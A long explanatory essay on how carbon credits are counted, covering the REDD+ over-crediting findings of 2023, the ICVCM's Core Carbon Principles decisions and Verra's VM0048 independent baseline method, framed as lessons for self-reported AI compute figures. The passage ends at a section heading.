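# Integrity reforms in carbon markets after the over-crediting scandals, and what they offer compute reporting

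## How does a carbon credit get its number, and what went wrong?

A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent that a developer says its project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. "Equivalent" means that other greenhouse gases count according to their warming effect. Companies buy credits to offset their own emissions, and some then call a product or a flight carbon neutral. On the voluntary market, where companies buy by choice rather than to meet a legal cap, the largest share of trade has come from REDD+, which credits projects that reduce deforestation and forest degradation or otherwise conserve forest.

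In 2023, scientists and journalists reported that most of the REDD+ credits they had examined represented little or no real reduction in emissions. Market bodies have since changed who supplies the estimates behind the credits. Their experience is relevant to AI regulation because some rules for advanced AI depend on how much computing power a company used to train a model, and the company itself makes the estimates behind the figure it reports.

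### The formula and its leverage

A subtraction gives the number of credits:

credits = baseline emissions − actual emissions − leakage

The baseline is the estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. Verra, the Washington non-profit that runs the largest crediting programme, gave an example in a January 2023 technical review. If clearing a large section of forest would have released 50 tonnes, and people clear only a small section and release 10, the project has reduced emissions by 40 tonnes. Leakage covers emissions that the project causes or displaces outside its boundary, such as when farmers who can no longer clear a protected forest clear the one next door.

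In a forest project, the developer calculates each emissions term by multiplying activity data (the area of forest lost per year, measured or expected) by an emission factor (the tonnes released per hectare cleared). The certification report for the Mai Ndombe project in the Democratic Republic of Congo put the forest's carbon stock at 876.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare. *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets* (West, Bomfim and Haya, 2024) used this figure to reconstruct the project's baseline. At that rate, each extra hectare of predicted clearing adds about 877 credits before deductions.

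Because credits are the difference between two larger numbers, a modest error in the baseline becomes a large error in the credits. A project with a true baseline of 100 tonnes, actual emissions of 80 tonnes and no leakage has earned 20 credits. If the developer overstates the baseline by 20%, the number of credits doubles to 40. In general, if the true baseline is B, actual emissions are A and the developer overstates the baseline by a fraction e, the project receives eB surplus credits regardless of how much it cut emissions. As a share of the credits the project deserved, the surplus is eB/(B − A), which grows as the real reduction shrinks.

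| Actual emissions | Credits with the true baseline of 100 | Credits with a baseline of 120 | Surplus as a share of justified credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 | 20% |
| 80 | 20 | 40 | 100% |
| 95 | 5 | 25 | 400% |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | no credit justified |

A project is additional if its emissions reduction would not have happened without the income from credits. A project whose actual emissions equal its true baseline fails this test. It may, for example, be a well-run reserve in a forest that nobody was going to clear. It can still sell credits if its baseline is inflated.

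Nobody can observe a project's baseline, because once the project starts, the same forest without the project does not exist. In Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023), Thales West, an environmental geographer at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam who once developed and audited such projects, called it "relatively simple" to measure deforestation from satellites. The hard part is estimating how much deforestation would have happened without the project. If a forest is still standing after ten years, the project may have saved it, or it may never have been in danger. A bad baseline can therefore go unnoticed for the whole life of a project, and researchers can only infer the correct one from other land or other years.

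### Who takes part, and what each gains from a high number

The project developer runs the project and earns money from its credits. The crediting programme writes or approves the rules, registers projects and issues credits. The developer normally chooses and pays the verifier, an accredited auditor that checks the developer's claims. The buyer uses the credits or resells them.

According to Verra's review, before a project is registered, the developer studies the patterns and risks of deforestation in and around the project area and calculates a baseline, which an auditor validates. After each period of operation, the developer measures how much forest has been lost, subtracts the actual emissions from the baseline to calculate the reductions, and has an auditor verify them. Verra then decides on the request for credits. Under the older rules, the baseline was a forecast that normally stood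 for ten years, so the credits depended partly on a prediction, although Verra stresses that it issues them only for reductions already delivered and never on a developer's predictions.

Developers benefit from a high baseline because each surplus tonne gives them one more credit to sell. Swinfield, Williams and colleagues write in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (2026) that certification bodies also have a financial incentive to produce more credits. Verifiers depend on fees from clients who want a large number. Buyers gain less directly, from plentiful supply and low prices; Swinfield and colleagues expect that credible baselines would mean far fewer credits and higher prices. The risk of a greenwashing accusation does give buyers a reason to want accuracy, but an accusation would come later, if at all, and no party to the sale earns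 more at the time from a lower count.

### How developers forecast deforestation

Most REDD+ projects calculated their credits using one of four Verra rulebooks, called methodologies (VM0006, VM0007, VM0009 and VM0015). West, Bomfim and Haya analyzed these methodologies step by step.

A project area is almost entirely standing forest, so it has almost no past deforestation to extrapolate from. The developer therefore chose a reference region, a wider area that was supposed to face similar pressures, and measured how much forest it had lost, typically over the previous ten years. The rules on how similar the two areas had to be varied. Under VM0006 and VM0015, features such as slope and elevation generally had to fall within 10% of the project's values, while VM0007 allowed 20 or 30% and VM0009 set no range. At Mai Ndombe, which used VM0009, the reference region was about 650 kilometres from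 the project and was apparently more populous and closer to large markets.

Next the developer projected the regional loss forward. The options included a historical average, a regression line through past years and, in VM0015, any other modelling approach. VM0009 required a logistic curve, which climbs steeply early on and can put a sudden jump in projected deforestation at the start of the project.

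Finally, the developer had to assign part of the predicted regional loss to the project. VM0006 and VM0009 divided the loss in proportion to area. VM0007 and VM0015 used a risk map, for which software scored every pixel in the region by features such as its distance from roads and rivers. The predicted clearing was then assigned to the riskiest pixels first. Only clearing inside the project boundary counted towards the baseline, so the developer stood to make more money from a map that placed more of it there.

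To test how much these choices mattered, West, Bomfim and Haya built seven alternative baselines for each of four registered projects, using options that the methodologies allowed. On average, a project's highest alternative was more than 14 times its lowest. For the Russas project in Brazil, two mapping algorithms under the same methodology gave 8,713 and 320 hectares of expected clearing over the first five years. The developer registered 3,199 hectares. Across the four projects, 23 of the 28 alternatives were lower than the registered baseline. Differences in data explain part of that gap, and for Mai Ndombe the researchers replaced the distant reference region with one around the project.

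The methodologies did include a test for the risk maps. The developer compared a map's predictions for a past period with the clearing that took place, and scored the agreement from 0 to 100%. Early versions of VM0007 and VM0015 required a minimum score of 40, 60 or 80%, depending on the type of landscape. Later versions set a far lower minimum. An earlier review by West of nine projects found a best score of 11.7% and three scores below 1%, yet all nine baselines had passed validation. High scores are rare in this kind of modelling, which may explain the lower minimum but is a weak reason for issuing credits based on maps that score so poorly.

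### The 2023 investigations

The Guardian reported on 18 January 2023 that more than 90% of Verra's rainforest credits were likely to be "phantom credits" (Greenfield, *Over 90% of Rainforest Carbon Offsets By Top Provider Worthless*). It worked with the German weekly Die Zeit and the investigative outlet SourceMaterial. Part of their evidence was a preprint by West and others. The European Forest Institute, where the preprint's second author works, confirms this in *Study finds carbon offset projects are overstating climate impacts*. The journalists combined results for 29 projects from two of West's studies to reach a figure of 94%, but did not publish the calculation.

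*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, a 2023 preprint by West, Wunder and colleagues, covered 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia. *Science* published the final version that August. The researchers replaced each developer's forecast with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of real places outside the project. They looked for areas in the same country that had similar physical features and similar deforestation pressure before the project began, then weighted them so that the blend matched the site's earlier record of forest loss. They used deforestation in the blend after the start date to estimate what would have happened without the project. Some projects had more than one site, which brought the total to 31, and the researchers dropped five sites where the match was poor.

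The developers of 18 projects had published enough about their baselines to allow a comparison in credits. Their forecasts implied 89 million credits up to 2020. According to the *Science* figures that Mongabay reported, only 6.1% of these represented additional reductions. More than 60 million credits, or 68%, came from projects with no statistically significant effect on deforestation. The rest came from projects that had reduced deforestation by less than they claimed. The share of credits not backed by additional reductions was therefore 94%, the same as the newspapers' figure, but it comes from a different set of projects, none of them in Brazil.

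West and colleagues offered three explanations for the high baselines: poor foresight, ten-year terms that discouraged correction, and deliberate inflation to sell more credits. They couldn't determine from their data how much each contributed, because a developer who honestly extrapolated from a decade of rapid deforestation would have arrived at a similar baseline to one who inflated it deliberately.

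### Verra's objections

Verra rejected the findings in January and again in August, when its *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) called the conclusions "patently unreliable". Several of its objections concern the comparison areas, which West's team matched on physical features and past forest loss but not on forest type, farming practices or access to markets. Projects on Colombia's Pacific side were compared with areas in the Amazon and the Andes. Each blend contained between one and nine areas, and two had only one. *The REDD controversy*, by the carbon credit rating firm Calyx Global, responds that a blend that tracks the project's earlier deforestation can serve as a prediction whatever mix of causes produced the match, at least as long as the past remains a guide. Verra's objection to distant comparison areas is also weakened by its own acceptance of a distant reference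 region for Mai Ndombe.

A more serious objection is that developers choose forests because a threat is approaching. If so, comparison areas with equally little past deforestation would understate the danger, and matching on history would not reveal it. The available evidence suggests otherwise. Swinfield and colleagues examined 17 projects with mapped reference regions and found the project areas harder to reach and more densely forested than the regions developers had compared them with. They also cite work suggesting that an unmeasured factor would need several times the influence of the strongest measured one to overturn the finding of over-crediting.

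Verra also objected to the satellite data, a global record of tree cover that can miss forest loss. If such data missed clearing in the comparison areas, the projects would look less effective than they were. Swinfield and colleagues tested this objection more generally in 36 project areas, using a different dataset from the one in the *Science* paper. Their European Union dataset showed median forest loss of 0.26% a year, more than the 0.17% in the developers' own reports. They could not repeat the test in the reference regions because developers had not reported deforestation rates there.

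Verra fairly objected that the newspapers had compared results with developers' early predictions, when projects usually end up with fewer credits than predicted. The 89 million in West's study is also such a prediction. But according to the preprint, the 18 projects had issued 62 million credits by November 2021, and the synthetic controls supported about 5.5 million, which is still less than a tenth.

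Verra's remaining complaint was that the study covered only 24 of its 93 registered REDD projects. The later synthesis by Swinfield and colleagues combined six evaluations of 44 projects, 45% of those that had produced credits by 2020. West is a co-author and two of the six evaluations are his, so the synthesis is not fully independent of his earlier work. It found that 36 of the 44 projects had reduced deforestation, although for many the individual effect was too small or too uncertain to be statistically significant. The claim that most projects achieved nothing therefore looks too harsh. But the synthesis did support the claim of over-crediting. In total, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported, with a 95% interval from 5.4 to 26.5. That ratio depends heavily on a few very large projects, and it falls to about 4 without the nine biggest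 issuers. Three projects had claimed too little.

### Kariba, and three separate jobs

The evidence of over-crediting at the Kariba project in Zimbabwe comes from a review by Verra, not from synthetic controls. Verra suspended the project in October 2023 after an article in the New Yorker, and later reviewed its carbon accounting. It found that deforestation in the project's reference area had been far lower than the developer had forecast. Of the 26,822,953 credits issued, 15,220,520 (57%) were in excess. Buyers had already used 10.3 million of the excess credits, and those remain valid in Verra's registry. Kariba's methodology, VM0009, required a project to make up any excess from later credits, but the developer, Carbon Green Investments, withdrew the project from the registry before that could happen.

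Yet the parties appear to have followed the rules. South Pole, which had prepared the project's carbon accounts, says in its *Response to Verra’s final update on its Section 6 review* (2026) that Verra's review confirmed the methodology was used correctly. South Pole has an obvious interest in that reading, but it fits Verra's own explanation that the forecast was at fault. NewsDay's *Kariba carbon credits dispute escalates* reports that the project had gone through five rounds of checks.

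A project can pass its audits and still receive more than twice the credits it should have, because even a conscientious verifier could confirm that the developer had followed an approved method and still approve a number that was far too high. The methods set out which data, formulas and choices were acceptable. Verra approved them, but outside organisations drafted them, some with projects of their own. Wildlife Works, for example, co-wrote VM0009 and also wrote the project documents for Mai Ndombe, which used it. Under the older rules, the developer chose the reference region, the forecast and the emission factors, and reported how much forest had been lost. The verifier then compared the developer's work with the method. Developers could choose among four approved methods, and across these the highest baseline for a project averaged more than 14 times the lowest.

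Reformers can reassign one of these jobs, or part of one, without reassigning the rest. Under Verra's replacement forest method, outside data providers produce the baseline, but the developer still selects the emission factors and monitors the forest, as Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026) explains.

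## What do the Core Carbon Principles test, and what have they decided?

Crediting programmes approve their own methodologies. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), an independent non-profit funded by charitable foundations, now also assesses both the programmes and their methodologies against its ten Core Carbon Principles (CCPs). A credit can carry the CCP label only if the ICVCM has approved both its programme and its methodology.

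The ICVCM was founded in 2021, before the newspaper investigations. It published the principles in March 2023 after a consultation that drew more than 5,000 comments, according to *The Core Carbon Principles Impact Report 2025* (ICVCM, 2025). The detailed rules followed in July 2023, and *Core Carbon Principles, Assessment Framework and Assessment Procedure* (ICVCM, 2024) contains a later version. The rules draw on work by an earlier taskforce on scaling up the voluntary market, on the offsetting rules for international airlines, and on work by Calyx Global, the rating firm that later criticised one of the ICVCM's most important approvals.

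A governing board makes the decisions. ICVCM (2026) lists 19 members in the report of its July 2026 meeting: a chair, 13 independents, three market participants and two representatives of Indigenous peoples and local communities. The market participants cannot vote on assessments because the ICVCM treats them as having a conflict of interest in every one. Independent members must declare conflicts before each vote. An expert panel gives technical advice, and a committee of independent board members recommends a decision, but neither can bind the board. The full evaluation reports are confidential, so outsiders see only the decision, its conditions and sometimes published observations.

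### Ten principles and two approvals

Four of the principles concern how a programme operates, and require effective governance, a registry that tracks each credit, public information about projects, and independent auditing. Another four concern the effect on the climate, and require reductions to be additional, permanent (or covered by arrangements to compensate if the carbon escapes), robustly quantified, and counted only once. The last two cover social and environmental safeguards and the transition to net zero emissions.

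The ICVCM assesses the programme first. In July 2026, for example, the board approved Plan Vivo's programme on condition that its projects use accredited auditing bodies instead of individual experts. The ICVCM then assesses each version of a methodology separately. Experts or a working group of interested parties compare the methodology with the criteria, the programme responds to a draft report, the committee makes a recommendation and the board votes. The board can approve the methodology with or without conditions, require changes first, or refuse it.

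The label therefore means that an eligible programme issued the credit under an approved version of a methodology, with any conditions met. The developer or data provider, the verifier and the programme remain responsible for calculating and checking the project's baseline, and the ICVCM does neither. It does require annual reports from programmes and carry out spot checks, but to monitor whether programmes still comply with the principles. The ICVCM's *Decision on the approval of a carbon-credit Category* (2025), which approves Verra's replacement forest method, VM0048, includes a disclaimer that an assessment is "an opinion, not a statement of fact" and depends wholly on information from the programme.

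If the ICVCM had approved the methodology behind the Kariba project, the project's excess credits could have carried the label. How well the label protects buyers therefore depends mainly on how strictly the ICVCM judges methodologies.

### The tests for quantification

The Assessment Framework, the part of the ICVCM's rules that turns the principles into criteria, sets two probability tests for over-crediting. For the projects that use a methodology, it must be "likely" that the credited reductions are not overestimated. For any single project, it must be "very unlikely" that they can be very significantly overestimated. The ICVCM takes both terms from the UN's climate science panel, which defines "likely" as a probability of 66 to 100% and "very unlikely" as 0 to 10%. If C stands for credited reductions and R for real ones, the tests are roughly:

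P(C ≤ R) ≥ 66%, and P(C is far above R) ≤ 10%

A methodology can therefore pass with a one-in-three chance of some over-crediting. The criterion sets no numerical threshold for a "very significant" overestimate, so two assessors who agree about a methodology's errors could still disagree about whether it passes.

Assessors must consider the combined effect of every cause of uncertainty: the assumed baseline scenario, the equations and models, the parameters and the measurements. A methodology can allow for this uncertainty by making a deduction. If a project's estimated reduction is 100 tonnes and the estimate could plausibly be 20 tonnes too high, the methodology might credit only 80. But a footnote describes such a deduction as only one option, so a methodology can pass without one if it is conservative in some other way.

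More specific criteria cover each part of the credit formula. The methodology must select the baseline conservatively, accounting for alternative scenarios and enforced laws. It must provide for updates when circumstances change, use comparable methods for baseline and project emissions, and deduct leakage. The credited reduction must also result from the project, not from outside changes such as a fall in crop prices that makes clearing forest less profitable.

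The criteria are much less strict about who supplies the estimates. A methodology must ensure that any incentive for the developer to inflate the baseline is "taken into account". A footnote gives the example of unplanned deforestation, where the programme or an independent party it chooses could provide the baseline or its key parameters. Otherwise, developers may keep choosing the inputs if the rules for choosing them are conservative enough. A programme can also argue that an alternative approach meets the same threshold. The Framework therefore allows but does not require independent baseline-setting, the reform that most directly addresses the developer's conflict of interest.

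### Renewable energy and cookstoves

The ICVCM's largest refusal concerned additionality, not baselines. In July 2024 its board rejected eight renewable-energy methodologies because they did not test rigorously enough whether a wind farm or solar plant would have gone ahead without credits. The ICVCM's *Carbon credits from current renewable energy methodologies will not receive high-integrity CCP®* put the number of affected unretired credits, those not yet used by buyers, at about 236 million. Credits from these methodologies made up nearly a third of the voluntary market.

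The board approved a revised methodology, Verra's VMR0017, on 30 April 2026, with a condition. An analysis must show that income from credits decisively improves the project's economics and lifts its financial return to or above a required benchmark (ICVCM, 2026). Suppose investors need a 10% return and a solar plant would earn 8% without credits. If credits raise the return to 10.5%, the plant can meet the condition. If they raise the return only to 9%, the plant fails, because the credits would not make it worth building. A plant that would earn 12% without credits should fail too. The result depends on forecasts of costs and revenues, and the condition does not specify who should supply them. Credits issued before the approval do not qualify for the label, according to the ICVCM's *Integrity Council announces new batch of assessment decisions*.

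The ICVCM intervened more directly in the numbers for cookstoves. A project that distributes efficient stoves earns credits because households burn less wood. Only the wood that would not have grown back counts towards the reduction in carbon dioxide, so developers multiply the total saving by the "fraction of non-renewable biomass". The market average was 0.86, according to the ICVCM's *Integrity Council approves three cookstove methodologies among latest decisions*. Developers who use that fraction assume that 86% of the saved wood would not have grown back.

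The three approvals, in early 2025, required the fraction to come from a specified model of fuelwood supply, known as MoFuSS, or, until the end of 2025, from a UN default value of 0.3. The ICVCM expected labelled credits to use fractions typically below 0.5. In the simplest formulas, credits are proportional to this fraction, so a cut from 0.86 to 0.5 would remove about 42% of them and a cut to 0.3 about 65%. Developers kept more freedom in how they estimated fuel consumption. They could measure it in people's kitchens or in a controlled cooking test, or use the methodology's default values with cross-checks on the savings.

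The board refused two other cookstove methodologies. These were AMS-II.G, which came from the UN's older Clean Development Mechanism and which the crediting programme Gold Standard also used, and Gold Standard's own simplified methodology. The ICVCM found that the older methods did not measure fuel consumption and continued stove use rigorously enough. The simplified methodology was refused on 27 February because it failed the criteria on baseline emissions and project emissions (ICVCM, 2025). The board refused two methodologies for household biogas units on similar grounds.

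The campaign group Carbon Market Watch, in *ICVCM hits on promising recipe for cookstoves methodologies* (2025), welcomed the refusals and called one of the approved methods, which meters the energy used for cooking, among the most robust available. It objected to the approval of two others, Gold Standard's TPDDTEC cookstove method and Verra's VM0050, because it thought the conditions overlooked other sources of over-crediting. Even so, the cookstove decisions are the clearest case in which the ICVCM restricted a parameter that had inflated credits. It made the label conditional on the value coming from a particular source, so it did not have to estimate the value for each project itself.

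### Labels and prices

By spring 2026 the board had approved 40 methodologies and found that 25 did not meet the criteria, according to the ICVCM. The ICVCM estimated from data supplied by the research firm MSCI on 20 April that 107 million credits could use the label. Of these, 63 million were still available and 44 million had been retired or cancelled. These figures are rough, because in January the ICVCM's *Integrity Council announces assessment decisions on Reforestation, Improved Forest Management* had put the retired or cancelled total at 53 million, and retirement is permanent, so the true number cannot have fallen. The count of methodologies may also have changed since, because the board began a written vote on four more in July 2026.

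The number of approved methodologies overstates how much of the existing supply passed. Most approvals went to new versions under which few credits had been issued, and conditions exclude many credits issued under older versions. The ICVCM expected 2.7 million of the 13.3 million credits already issued under one American forest-management methodology to qualify immediately. It also approved a rice-growing methodology under which about 50,000 credits had been issued, and understood that none of them met the conditions. Its rejection of the old renewable-energy methodologies alone affected more than twice as many credits as all its approvals had made eligible by April 2026.

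There is some evidence that buyers pay more for the label. The ICVCM, citing an analysis by Calyx Global and ClearBlue Markets, reports an average premium of "up to 25%" across project types. It also reports that the price of landfill gas credits rose 35% after approval in 2024. To and Gupte (2024), writing for S&P Global, found a larger gap in offers for credits from methane collection. Sellers asked $6.28 a tonne for labelled credits in June 2024, when S&P's general price for methane collection credits was $3.47. By October the offers had fallen to $4.85, against $3.40. Sellers may not have received the prices they asked, and a carbon analyst told To and Gupte that interest in labelled credits had not necessarily led to wider demand. These comparisons also do not establish how much of the premium comes from the label itself, since labelled credits may differ from others in age, location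 or quality.

Even a genuine 25% premium may not cover the cost of stricter accounting. A developer that sells 100 credits at $10 earns $1,000. At $12.50, it needs to sell 80 to earn the same amount, so it earns less if the approved methodology removes more than 20% of its credits. A cookstove project whose non-renewable fraction falls from 0.86 to 0.5 would need a 72% premium to break even. The label is more attractive to developers who expect unlabelled credits to become hard to sell, or whose projects lose few credits under the new rules.

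### The approval of VM0048

On 11 November 2024 the board approved three methodologies for REDD+. Two came from Verra: VM0048, for individual projects, and a framework for jurisdictions with projects inside them. The third was TREES, the ART programme's standard for countries and large regions. The board later required changes to the separate TREES rules for areas with high forest cover and little deforestation. The approval of VM0048 covers only unplanned deforestation, not cases such as a company clearing a farming concession.

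None of the three had issued credits yet. To and Gupte reported that 21 projects in development under VM0048 could issue about 300 million credits in their first crediting period. They also reported that Verra had excluded its older REDD+ methodologies from the assessment. The ICVCM has therefore never formally judged the four methodologies behind most of the over-crediting, although credits issued under them cannot carry the label.

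Four days after the announcement, Calyx Global's *The ICVCM endorsement of project REDD* (2024) described VM0048 as a vast improvement. The firm particularly welcomed the transfer of baseline-setting from developers to an independent body. But it concluded that, "strictly speaking", VM0048 did not meet the Core Carbon Principles. The method uses a risk model to divide a jurisdiction's expected deforestation among areas of forest. Nobody estimates the error in that model, and the calculation of credits doesn't allow for it.

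Errors in the model matter because developers choose where to work. Suppose the model assigns 100 hectares of expected clearing to each of two forests, when the true figures are 50 and 150. The total is right, and if both forests host projects, the errors in their baselines cancel out. If only the first forest hosts a project, that project's baseline is twice what it should be. A developer who knows the area may prefer that forest, and a developer who doesn't is still more likely to stay in business there, because the project will earn too many credits.

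The ICVCM's *Observations in Relation to Category Assessment REDD+/JREDD* (2024) acknowledges this problem, giving the example of a forest that the model rates as high-risk although the government plans to protect it. The board approved VM0048 anyway, for two reasons. Securing land rights and finance takes so much effort that a developer might not choose a site just to benefit from an error in the first crediting period, and a later revision of the baseline would remove the advantage. The board added that once projects operate inside a jurisdiction-wide crediting programme, an excess in one place would be offset by a shortfall in another.

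These reasons make deliberate exploitation less likely, but much of the problem remains. A revision after the first period does not cancel credits already issued. A developer may also benefit from an error without looking for it. The offsetting works only if a programme limits credits across the whole jurisdiction, but the ICVCM also approved VM0048 for standalone projects. The observations contain no estimate of the model's error and no probability to compare with the 66% and 10% thresholds. The evaluation report may contain one, but it is confidential, so outsiders cannot check.

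The board also considered errors in the jurisdiction's projected total deforestation. All three methodologies assume that deforestation will continue at its recent average. If it is already falling for other reasons, projects receive credits for a decline they did not cause. The ICVCM found no evidence of a systemic decline in tropical countries "for reasons unrelated to policies that directly address deforestation" or to expected carbon payments. That wording excludes too much, because it leaves out declines caused by deforestation policy. If a government tightens its forest laws for reasons unrelated to carbon credits, a project should not earn credits for the resulting fall in clearing.

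Lambert Schneider, Juerg Fuessler, Quirin Oberpriller and Randall Spalding-Fecher, all current or former ICVCM experts, publicly disagreed with the approvals. In Oeko-Institut's *The ICVCM approval of three REDD methodologies presents risks to the integrity*, they compared average deforestation in 54 tropical countries in 2007–2016 with deforestation in 2017–2022. In Uganda, later deforestation was only 23% of the earlier average, so a baseline based on that average would have been more than four times too high. In Cameroon it was 213%, so the baseline would have been too low. The comparison does not show why deforestation changed, and conservation paid for by carbon credits may have caused some of the declines. But it counters the ICVCM's argument about the absence of a systemic decline, because large errors in individual countries can cause over-crediting even without a general trend if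 countries and projects with inflated baselines are more likely to take part.

The experts also raised the problem of the risk model and objected that developers still had some choice over how to calculate the carbon stored in the forest. They argued that none of the methodologies accounted for leakage across national borders.

Schneider had co-chaired the expert panel from 2021 to 2023. His research institute, Oeko-Institut, was a founding member of the ICVCM. According to the institute's *Statement on the withdrawal from the ICVCM expert panel*, it withdrew in September 2024, before the vote, because it feared that the ICVCM would approve credits that did not meet its own criteria. Fuessler (2024) announced his departure from the panel in December. He agreed that the new methodologies were real improvements, but warned that the market could receive millions of labelled credits that were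 non-additional or significantly over-credited.

An ICVCM spokesperson told Climate Home News that four of the 26 members of its advisory groups had disagreed, and that some of the risks they raised were unlikely to be material because of global deforestation trends. The spokesperson called disagreement a strength of a process that deliberately included many perspectives. Verra, ART and the forest developer Wildlife Works had representatives on the separate working group for REDD+, so two programmes took part in the group advising on their own methodologies, though they had no vote on the board. Verra dismissed the dissenting experts' criticisms as "at times flawed and inaccurate" and pointed to the overwhelming majority in favour.

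The critics have the stronger case on the wording of the Framework. Deductions are optional, so the lack of one does not by itself disqualify VM0048. But assessors must take account of uncertainty in models, and the published reasoning does not show that anyone measured the risk model's uncertainty or identified another safeguard large enough to cover it. The board appears to have accepted a judgement about how developers would behave instead of an estimate of the error. Whether VM0048 over-credits in practice remains open, and Calyx Global thought it impossible to know until it could assess actual projects.

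The board said it would consider requiring outside validation of risk profiles in the next version of the Framework, and it encouraged programmes to publish the differences between their models' results and observed deforestation. The ICVCM had planned to publish that version in 2025. In July 2026 the board adopted a procedure for interpreting and updating its rules, but the substantive work was still to come.

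## How is a forest baseline set without the project developer?

Under VM0048, the method whose approval divided the ICVCM's experts, the developer no longer forecasts deforestation. Mappers under contract to Verra estimate how much forest a whole state or country is likely to lose each year, then allocate that loss to areas on a map according to risk. A project's baseline is based on the loss allocated to the area inside its boundary. The developer still converts hectares into tonnes and reports the amount of forest cleared after the project began.

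The method, Verra's *Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and Forest Degradation* (2023), dates from 27 November 2023. Module VMD0055, *Estimation of Emission Reductions from Avoiding Unplanned Deforestation* (2024), gives the detailed procedure. Unplanned deforestation is clearing by people such as small farmers, ranchers and settlers, as opposed to a large clearance planned by a single company or owner. Verra sets each project's share unless a government already runs a registered programme for its whole territory under Verra's rules, in which case that programme normally sets it.

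### Measuring the jurisdiction's past loss

Verra begins by choosing the jurisdiction. It can always use the whole country, or it can use the boundaries of a government's own REDD+ programme or one or more neighbouring states or provinces that together cover at least 2.5 million hectares. Anyone may propose a boundary, but Verra decides. The jurisdiction replaces the reference region that developers used to choose. The Mai Ndombe project's reference region was about 650 kilometres away, and its jurisdiction is now Mai Ndombe province.

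The mappers then measure past deforestation, normally over ten years, by sampling plots across the jurisdiction. Analysts examine satellite images of each plot, with a resolution of 10 metres or finer, and record whether it had forest at the start and end of the period. If 2% of the plots in a state of 5 million hectares lost their forest, the estimated loss is 100,000 hectares, or 10,000 a year. If the mappers sampled some zones more densely than others, they weight the results by area. They leave out known commercial plantations, large natural disturbances and big planned clearances, which such a project does not set out to prevent.

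The module expresses the sampling error as U, half the width of the 90% confidence interval as a percentage of the estimate. An estimate with a U of 10% or less stands unchanged, and one with a U above 20% is inadmissible. Between those limits, the mappers reduce the estimate:

discount = U × 0.4307 / 1.6449 ≈ 0.26 × U

At a U of 15%, the discount is 3.9%, which reduces an estimate of 10,000 hectares a year to about 9,607. The figure of 0.4307 corresponds to a one-sided confidence level of 66.67%, so there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true past loss was at least as large as the discounted estimate. This is similar to the ICVCM's threshold for "likely". An estimate with a U of 10% or less is not discounted, so it is about as likely to be too high as too low.

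The discount covers only errors in measuring the past. The mappers project the average rate of the reference period forward without fitting a trend. This rules out devices such as VM0009's logistic curve, but the baseline then misses any real change in the rate.

### Mapping where the forest went

The sample gives the amount of forest lost but not its location, so the mappers also build a forest-cover benchmark map. The map records whether each pixel, a square no more than 30 metres across, was forested at the start, midpoint and end of the reference period. The mappers reduce the eight possible combinations to four classes: no forest at the start, forest throughout, cleared in the first half, and cleared in the second half. Forest cleared in the first half still counts as cleared if trees have returned by the end.

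The map has to pass an accuracy check against sampled points. At least 70% of the area mapped as deforested must really have been deforested, and the map must capture at least 70% of the real deforestation. For forest standing at the end of the period, both figures must exceed 90%. The thresholds fall to 60% for deforestation and 80% for standing forest where at least half of the jurisdiction's forest has a canopy covering less than half the ground. Errors in the map do not change the jurisdiction's total, which comes from the sample, but they can shift expected clearing from one place to another.

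At this stage, a developer may submit its own map of the project and its surroundings. The mappers test it and the official map on the same points. If the developer's map is on average at least five percentage points more accurate, both for standing forest and for deforestation, the mappers must use it. A developer has little reason to submit a map that would lower its baseline, so the corrections mappers receive may tend to raise baselines. But the accuracy test makes it hard to profit from an inaccurate map.

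### Predicting where clearing will happen next

*Unplanned Deforestation Allocation (UDef-A)* (Eastman, Pontius and Dickson, 2024) sets out the algorithm that turns the benchmark map into a forecast. Eastman and Pontius wrote it for Clark Labs, a mapping research group at Clark University, and Dickson for the consultancy TerraCarbon. Their simplest model, also called the benchmark, uses a pixel's distance from the forest edge and the administrative district it is in. Distance matters because people mostly clear forest they can easily reach. One study they cite found that up to 77% of deforestation took place within 100 metres of the edge.

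The benchmark model works as follows:

1. The mappers find the distance from the edge within which 99.5% of the reference period's clearing took place. In the authors' example state this is 2,175 metres. All forest beyond it goes into the lowest of 30 risk classes.
2. They divide the forest between the edge and that limit into 29 bands, narrow near the edge and progressively wider further in. In the example, the band at the edge is less than 5 metres wide and the furthest is about 300.
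3. They overlay the bands on a map of districts. The example state has 144 municipalities, which gives up to 4,320 combinations of risk class and municipality.
4. For each combination, they calculate the share of forest pixels that people cleared during the reference period.
5. They redraw the bands around the current forest edge, because clearing has moved it, and give each remaining forest pixel the share from the matching combination. A 30-metre pixel covers 0.09 hectares, so a share of 0.2 means an expected loss of 0.018 hectares.
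6. They scale all the pixels so that they add up to the total from the sample. If the pixels come to 48,000 hectares over six years and the sample implies 60,000, the mappers multiply every pixel by 1.25. They cap any pixel that would lose more than its own area and repeat the scaling until the total matches. Dividing by the number of years gives an annual figure.

The mappers must also build at least two alternative models, which can use other variables such as distance to roads, distance to towns and population density. They compare the models by fitting each one to the first half of the reference period and using it to predict clearing in the second half, which is already known. They scale every prediction to the actual total, so the predictions differ only in where the clearing occurs.

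The comparison uses a grid of cells about as large as the jurisdiction's median REDD+ project, or 100,000 hectares if the median is unknown. For each cell, the mappers calculate the absolute difference between modelled and actual clearing. The model's score is the median of these differences, and lower is better. An alternative qualifies only if it beats the benchmark both in fitting the first half and in predicting the second. Verra adopts the best-performing map for the whole validity period.

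The test is relative because, according to Eastman and colleagues, no accepted accuracy threshold exists for such maps, so an alternative only has to improve on a simple model. The benchmark's median error in fitting their example state was 316 hectares per cell, which they give as 0.3% of the median project's size. That percentage understates the error, because credits depend on the expected clearing, which may itself be only a few hundred hectares. The median also doesn't show how large the errors are in the worst cells. Still, the developer no longer chooses the model, and at Russas that choice could greatly change the baseline.

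### Dividing the total among projects

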